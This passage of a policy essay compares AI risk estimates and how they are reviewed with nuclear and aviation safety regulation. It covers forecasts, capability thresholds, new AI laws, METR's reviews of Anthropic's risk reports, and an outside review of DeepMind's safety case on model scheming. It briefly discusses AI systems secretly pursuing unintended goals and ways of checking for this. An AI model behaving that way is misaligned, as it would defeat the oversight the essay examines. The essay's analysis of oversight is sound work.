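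Researchers could find out who exaggerates rare risks in general by scoring forecasts of events such as rare floods or bank failures, but they would still have to assume that skill at these forecasts carries over to extinction by AI. The lack of a reference class is therefore a stronger objection to estimates of extinction risk than the inability to score them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and because some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. This is plausible, but the same bias can't explain much of both the LEAP experts' 2% and Amodei's 25%, and the virology test shows that forecasters can also underestimate AI.

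### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that a single probability suits this subject badly, but would replace it with other numbers, such as "belief" and "plausibility". If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, then at least one side has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its plausibility is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 represents your ignorance about the three unseen sides.

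Lohn suggests asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. An expert who says 25% might mean 25% certainty of disaster and 75% certainty of safety. Another might also say 25% but have only 0.1% certainty of disaster and 0.3% certainty of safety, which is the same one-to-three ratio, with the remaining 99.6% being ignorance. More research could change the second expert's mind a great deal, and a policymaker would want to know that. But these numbers are also subjective, and someone who must decide today still has to choose how to account for the ignorance.

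### Which estimates the replies can defend

Carlsmith argues against sceptics that people who try to influence the future are already betting on it, whether or not they state a probability. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus likewise defends giving probabilities for unique and rare events as an aid to policy.

Suppose delaying a new AI system would cost $50 billion and halve the risk of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The delay is worth its cost if the risk without it is above 0.1%. A government has to decide whether to delay the system even if it refuses to estimate the risk, just as the plant owner has to decide whether to buy a safety device.

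This reply does apply to extinction. It shows that a government can't avoid making a judgement, but it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 6% to one of 0.4%. It is also an objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice, which is to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. One of their readers objected that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

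Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which an estimate of the total risk does not show. If the delay removed only a hundredth of the risk instead of half, it would be worth $50 billion only if the risk were above 5%. The delay would then be worth that amount at AIRO's 6% but not at the LEAP experts' 2%.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This argument uses the change in risk, so it doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, and it is a good reason to look into inexpensive research. But the 0.1% is itself a guess, and the eight million figure is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk is 2%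 and mathematicians remove a thousandth of it, they would save 160,000 lives on average.

Hickman also argues, according to a summary of *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that probabilities let people hold forecasters to account for their predictions about AI progress. This is true for near-term questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. For example, the LEAP experts expect losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Researchers will soon be able to compare those figures with the actual total.

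Even near-term questions need careful wording. The LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models.

Scores on such questions can help test the early steps of a chain like Carlsmith's. AI progress since 2021 has made two of those steps, Feasibility and Incentives, more likely. If both had already come true and the other estimates stayed the same, the total would rise from 5% to about 10%. But the estimates differ most on whether people could regain control after a serious failure, and predicting benchmark scores or cybercrime losses well is little evidence that someone can predict that.

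## Publishing, reviewing and acting on AI risk assessments

Even if forecasters agreed on the probability of an AI disaster, somebody would still have to decide whether it was too high. That decision requires a limit to compare the estimate with and some reason to trust it. Nuclear and aviation regulators have spent decades working out both, while AI developers still mostly set their own limits and choose their own reviewers.

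### Limits for reactors and aircraft

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for American reactors. Under one of them, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Other accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the plant's contribution should stay below 5 in 10 million a year. Checking this requires estimates of wind, evacuation and radiation doses, so the NRC also uses a simpler goal that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

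A plant that misses the goal doesn't automatically have to close. The NRC mainly uses the figure to judge changes that owners propose. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, it normally considers a change that raises the core damage frequency by less than 1 in a million per year. For an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the owner also has to show that the plant's total frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per year. The NRC normally rejects anything larger.

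The invented plant has an estimated frequency of 11 in a million per year, which rises to 100 in a million while one backup pump is being repaired. Suppose the owner wants to spend 20 more days a year on pump repairs while the reactor is running. The average frequency would rise by 89 × 20/365, or about 5 in a million, to 16 in a million. The NRC could therefore consider the request, but it would also check whether enough safety margin and layers of protection remained.

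The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours applies to each type of failure separately. Regulators derived it from the accident record, in which airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. To match that record, a new design could have at most one such accident per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 types of failure that could destroy it, and gave each a hundredth of the allowed rate. A design with 1,000 such types could meet the limit for each and still be ten times as dangerous as the regulators intended.

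### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give an example of a risk threshold for AI, under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set such limits, but they want companies to start now and to use the limits mainly to choose capability thresholds.

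The invented extortion gangs show how the conversion works. Suppose society will tolerate at most $10 million a year of extra damage from AI, on top of the $4 million baseline. With AI, the gangs make 150 attempts a year and cause $1.1 million of damage per success, so the probability of success has to stay below

14 / (150 × 1.1) = 8.5%

In the example, gangs using AI reach valuable data half the time once they are inside a network, and then get paid 40% of the time. At those rates, they can get in at most 42% of the time without exceeding the risk limit. The experts estimate that they would get in 40% of the time with an AI that can solve only an easy benchmark task and 45% of the time with one that can solve a moderate task, so the capability threshold should lie between those two tasks.

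If victims paid 30% of the time instead of 40%, the gangs could get in up to 57% of the time before the damage exceeded the limit. The threshold would then move most of the way to the hardest task, for which the experts estimated 60%. Whether the developer had to restrict its model would depend on an assumption about how often companies pay ransoms, which no test of the model could verify. Koessler et al. are right that a capability threshold is easier to check than a risk estimate, but the threshold is no more accurate than the risk estimate used to set it.

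### Absolute prohibitions and probabilistic limits

Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors. They found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with a probabilistic assessment of everything else, and they want the same for AI.

Aircraft certification shows why both are useful. Besides the one-in-a-billion limit, the rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer can't justify relying on a single flight computer by calculating that it will fail once in a trillion hours. The requirement protects passengers if the calculation is wrong, and the chance of that is much higher than one in a trillion.

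Engineers can prove little about what an AI model will never do because, as Touzet and her co-authors acknowledge, nobody designed its internal logic by hand. They call for research into AI systems that engineers can verify are safe. Until that research succeeds, a rule that AI must never help start a pandemic is either an aspiration or a probabilistic limit that doesn't specify the probability.

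A prohibition works better when it covers an action that inspectors can check. A regulator could forbid a company to publish a model's weights or connect the model to a power grid's controls. The airline with the voucher assistant could cap the value of vouchers in ordinary software that the assistant can't change. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which also ban some things outright instead of weighing their risks. A ban also stops harmless uses, so it makes sense only where the worst outcome is very bad.

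Touzet and colleagues outline a framework in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for use. A company with a product to launch would then no longer decide how much risk was acceptable. But the regulator would need an estimate of the total risk, and no AI risk model yet provides one.

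### Why a partial model gives only a lower bound

The invented plant, at 11 core melts per million years, seems to easily meet the NRC's goal of at most 100. But if the analyst left out floods that cause another 100, the true figure is 111 and the plant misses the goal, even if the analysis of pumps was perfect.

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling, who thought that many current methods have this problem. The models cover only a few of a very large number of scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds. SaferAI, for instance, modelled nine of its 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack. Suppose the limit on damage from AI-assisted cybercrime is $100 million a year. If the nine scenarios add up to $130 million, the limit has been exceeded whatever the others contribute. If they add up to $30 million, the regulator still has to find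 out whether the others contribute more than $70 million.

The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the modelled scenarios are not too high. SaferAI assumed that defenders would not change their defences, which pushes its estimates up, so a total above the limit would also need checking.

Reactor analysts often deal with missing scenarios by showing that they add too little risk to matter. That is harder for a general-purpose AI model with countless uses. A regulator could instead reserve part of the risk limit for whatever the assessment leaves out, but the size of that reserve would be hard to choose. Rockets' initial risks ranged from about one to ten times the known risks, and AI has no such record. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the evidence should suit the purpose. A lower bound may be enough to decide which safeguard to build first, while showing that a system meets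 a limit requires cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a PRA. Developers of general-purpose models can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its signatories commit to modelling and estimating "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. The Code also lets developers express their estimates in words, so a rating such as "moderate" can be enough.

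California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law requires these developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their risk assessments and safeguards. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how they guard against severe harms, such as automated crime or help with biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents.

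| Rule | Harm it concerns | Limit on probability |
|---|---|---|
| NRC goal | Core damage | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Aircraft certification | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion flight-hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks | None set; developers make their own estimates |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | None set |
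| RAISE Act | Severe harms | None set |

SB 53 therefore quantifies the consequences but not their likelihood. One developer could tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of 50 deaths and another only a 1 in a million chance, and each could publish a framework that explained its choice. Leaving the likelihood unspecified is a sensible way to start if nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably. It also means a developer can comply with all three sets of rules without stating a numerical probability of harm.

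The US Congress has not passed a law of this kind. If it created a federal AI regulator, that regulator would have to decide how much danger is too much, as the NRC did for nuclear power plants in 1986.

A more modest idea is to have everyone estimate the same disaster. The US government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Using common scenarios would prevent the kind of confusion found in ASSURANCE, where teams analysed different lengths of the same pipe. But the estimated cost of a hypothetical attack measures only its severity, not its likelihood, and WASH-740 had the same limitation for reactor accidents.

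### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports on its models, and the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has reviewed parts of them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6.

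METR (2026) found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Like the Lewis group, METR judged the argument separately from its conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and several months of use had since shown that the model couldn't automate research in important fields.

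Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR published its original review alongside a second version that allowed for the expected changes. This is better than the handling of WASH-1400, where the team could leave most of one company's 45 objections unresolved. The review also came out within about three months, far faster than the Lewis review of WASH-1400. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had when the review came out.

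The terms of METR's access have varied. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report. Misalignment here means AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic could have removed any passage from the review or blocked its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. This is somewhat reassuring, but if a company can block unfavorable reviews, the published ones will tend to be favorable.

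METR had much more access for the section on automated research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that from August to October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and let it interview Anthropic's researchers. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

The review showed that the public report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally true, as were WASH-1400's charts of early deaths,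 but both left readers with too comfortable an impression.

The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but says the models may plausibly have crossed this threshold already. METR employee Ajeya Cotra went further and thought they appeared to have crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

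Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. With a range this wide, the wording of a threshold can matter more than the estimate. Suppose a company's threshold for adding safeguards is a factor of two. Given this estimate, the company would have to add them if the rule is to act unless it is confident that the factor is below two, but not if the rule is to act only once it is confident that the factor is above two.

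### Evidence that only the reviewer can see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared with the review, says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

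The public evidence included a combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa notes that METR gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can question those assumptions, as critics of WASH-1400 questioned its averaging, but they can't examine the redacted evidence that METR's judgement also rested on. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

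Redactions don't always matter much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A rule requiring reports to disclose whether redactions removed anything important is easy to follow and helps readers distinguish a report with a few missing details from one whose main evidence is hidden.

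The reviewer can also check only what the company provides. METR acknowledged after an earlier review that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for volunteering a lot of new and sometimes alarming information over 186 pages, but this praise assumed that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Voluntary disclosure deserves credit, but it is least reliable when a company has something serious to hide, and the public most needs the information in those cases.

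### Reviewing a published safety case from outside

Reviewers with no special access can still learn a lot if the developer publishes its argument. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people examined this safety case for about one day a week over three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end.

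The reviewers spent much of their effort working out what the safety case meant. It did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the document to make any decisions. They also didn't have the hazard analysis that such an argument would normally be based on, if there was one. A regulator could easily require this information, and reviewers who lack it may criticise claims that the safety case doesn't make.

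The safety case rested on the assumption that an AI under ordinary supervision would need great skill at concealment to do severe harm. As counterexamples, the reviewers cited two accidents in which a single faulty update did enormous damage without any concealment. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Because the review is also public, readers can see that the second example falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, though the first is enough to make their point.

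The exercise took about four person-months, very little compared with the Lewis group's year of work. It was possible only because Google DeepMind had chosen to publish.

### What should stay secret?

A risk model of cyberattacks shows where criminals most often fail and how much AI would help them at that step. Defenders need this information to decide what to protect, but criminals could also use it to choose what to automate. In cybersecurity, publishing it probably does only modest harm, since catalogues of attackers' methods are already public. For biological weapons, publishing even the list of steps may be dangerous.

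Redactions of commercial secrets are harder to judge. If details of Anthropic's research would help competitors build powerful AI sooner, keeping them secret may reduce risk as well as protect revenue, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for a given redaction. Anthropic's commercial interest is a poor reason to accept an unchecked safety claim, but the danger of speeding up competitors is real.

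Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the general findings and trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and numbers. Some thought that a model's structure would often be more useful to share than its inputs, which are more sensitive. The reactor reviews support this only in part. The Lewis group could criticise the averaging of control-rod failures from the method alone, but it needed the study's own numbers to find the mistake about strontium.

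Tiered disclosure can therefore work if somebody outside the company sees everything, is competent to redo the calculations, and can tell the public what is wrong. METR's November assessment came close to this, but Anthropic could still decline METR's individual requests for data, whereas a public authority could insist on an answer. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence, which would at least show it to people the company did not choose.

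### Who should do the reviewing?

The workshop participants wanted a firm separation between helping a developer and auditing it. Some proposed that developers build the basic risk models and that outside evaluators use their own information to challenge those models. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning reviewers at random so that developers can't pick sympathetic ones.

The Lewis group shows that independence depends on more than who pays. The NRC paid the group to review the NRC's own study, but it appointed past critics as well as past defenders. A pool of AI reviewers who share a background and hope for repeat business could be less independent than that group, even if nobody breaks a rule. Assigning reviewers at random addresses the hope for repeat business but not the shared background.

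In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. This gives insurers a good incentive to estimate the risk of moderate losses, such as fraud, accurately. The incentive is much weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Nuclear reactors needed government insurance cover in 1957 for much the same reason.

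The participants also proposed safe harbours, which would protect people who disclose a danger in good faith. A developer that reports a dangerous scenario before it has a fix may face lawsuits and bad publicity, so its lawyers will advise silence. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it reveals. Otherwise, a careless company could escape liability by confessing. The participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral body set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

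Reactor safety relied more on mandatory reporting. American plant owners must report significant events to the NRC, and its studies of near misses depend on those reports. A safe harbour is most useful for reporting what a law can't easily specify, such as a researcher's suspicion that a safeguard doesn't work. A safe harbour would not have changed the "siege mentality" of the NRC's staff over WASH-1400.

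### Several models and a body to compare them

The workshop participants largely agreed that the field should expect several competing risk models, and that this was an advantage. Models with different assumptions deserve more confidence if they give similar results, and if their results differ, the difference shows which assumptions matter.

The two earthquake studies from Livermore and the Electric Power Research Institute are a good precedent. Either one alone would have looked authoritative, but the gap between their results led people to look for the causes. Explaining the gap took years and a special committee, and competing models of AI risk may be out of date before anyone reconciles them. The models must also be independent enough to disagree, because two groups that use the same benchmark scores and the same language model as an expert will probably agree for the wrong reasons.

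Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight each model by how well it has predicted recent weather. For AI catastrophes there are no outcomes to score, so the weights would be another expert judgement. Publishing the separate results and explaining the differences would be more informative, at least until the models have a record of predicting smaller harms such as fraud.

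Some participants wanted an organisation like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to compare the models and give governments one overall account, though they also recognised the IPCC's weaknesses. It works by consensus, which lets governments press for cautious statements, and it has tended to understate how fast the climate would change. AI companies and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to want low estimates.

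The earthquake committee of the 1990s partly avoided this problem by asking experts to agree on how opinion was divided instead of on one answer. A panel on AI risk could do the same and publish signed dissents, as the Lewis group did. It would also need access to the developers' evidence and a regulator that had to reply to it. The Lewis report changed policy because the NRC had to answer to Congress for its study, and then had to send the criticism out with every copy of the study. Anthropic can publish METR's criticism without changing what it does, and no American regulator has to explain why it let a model go ahead.
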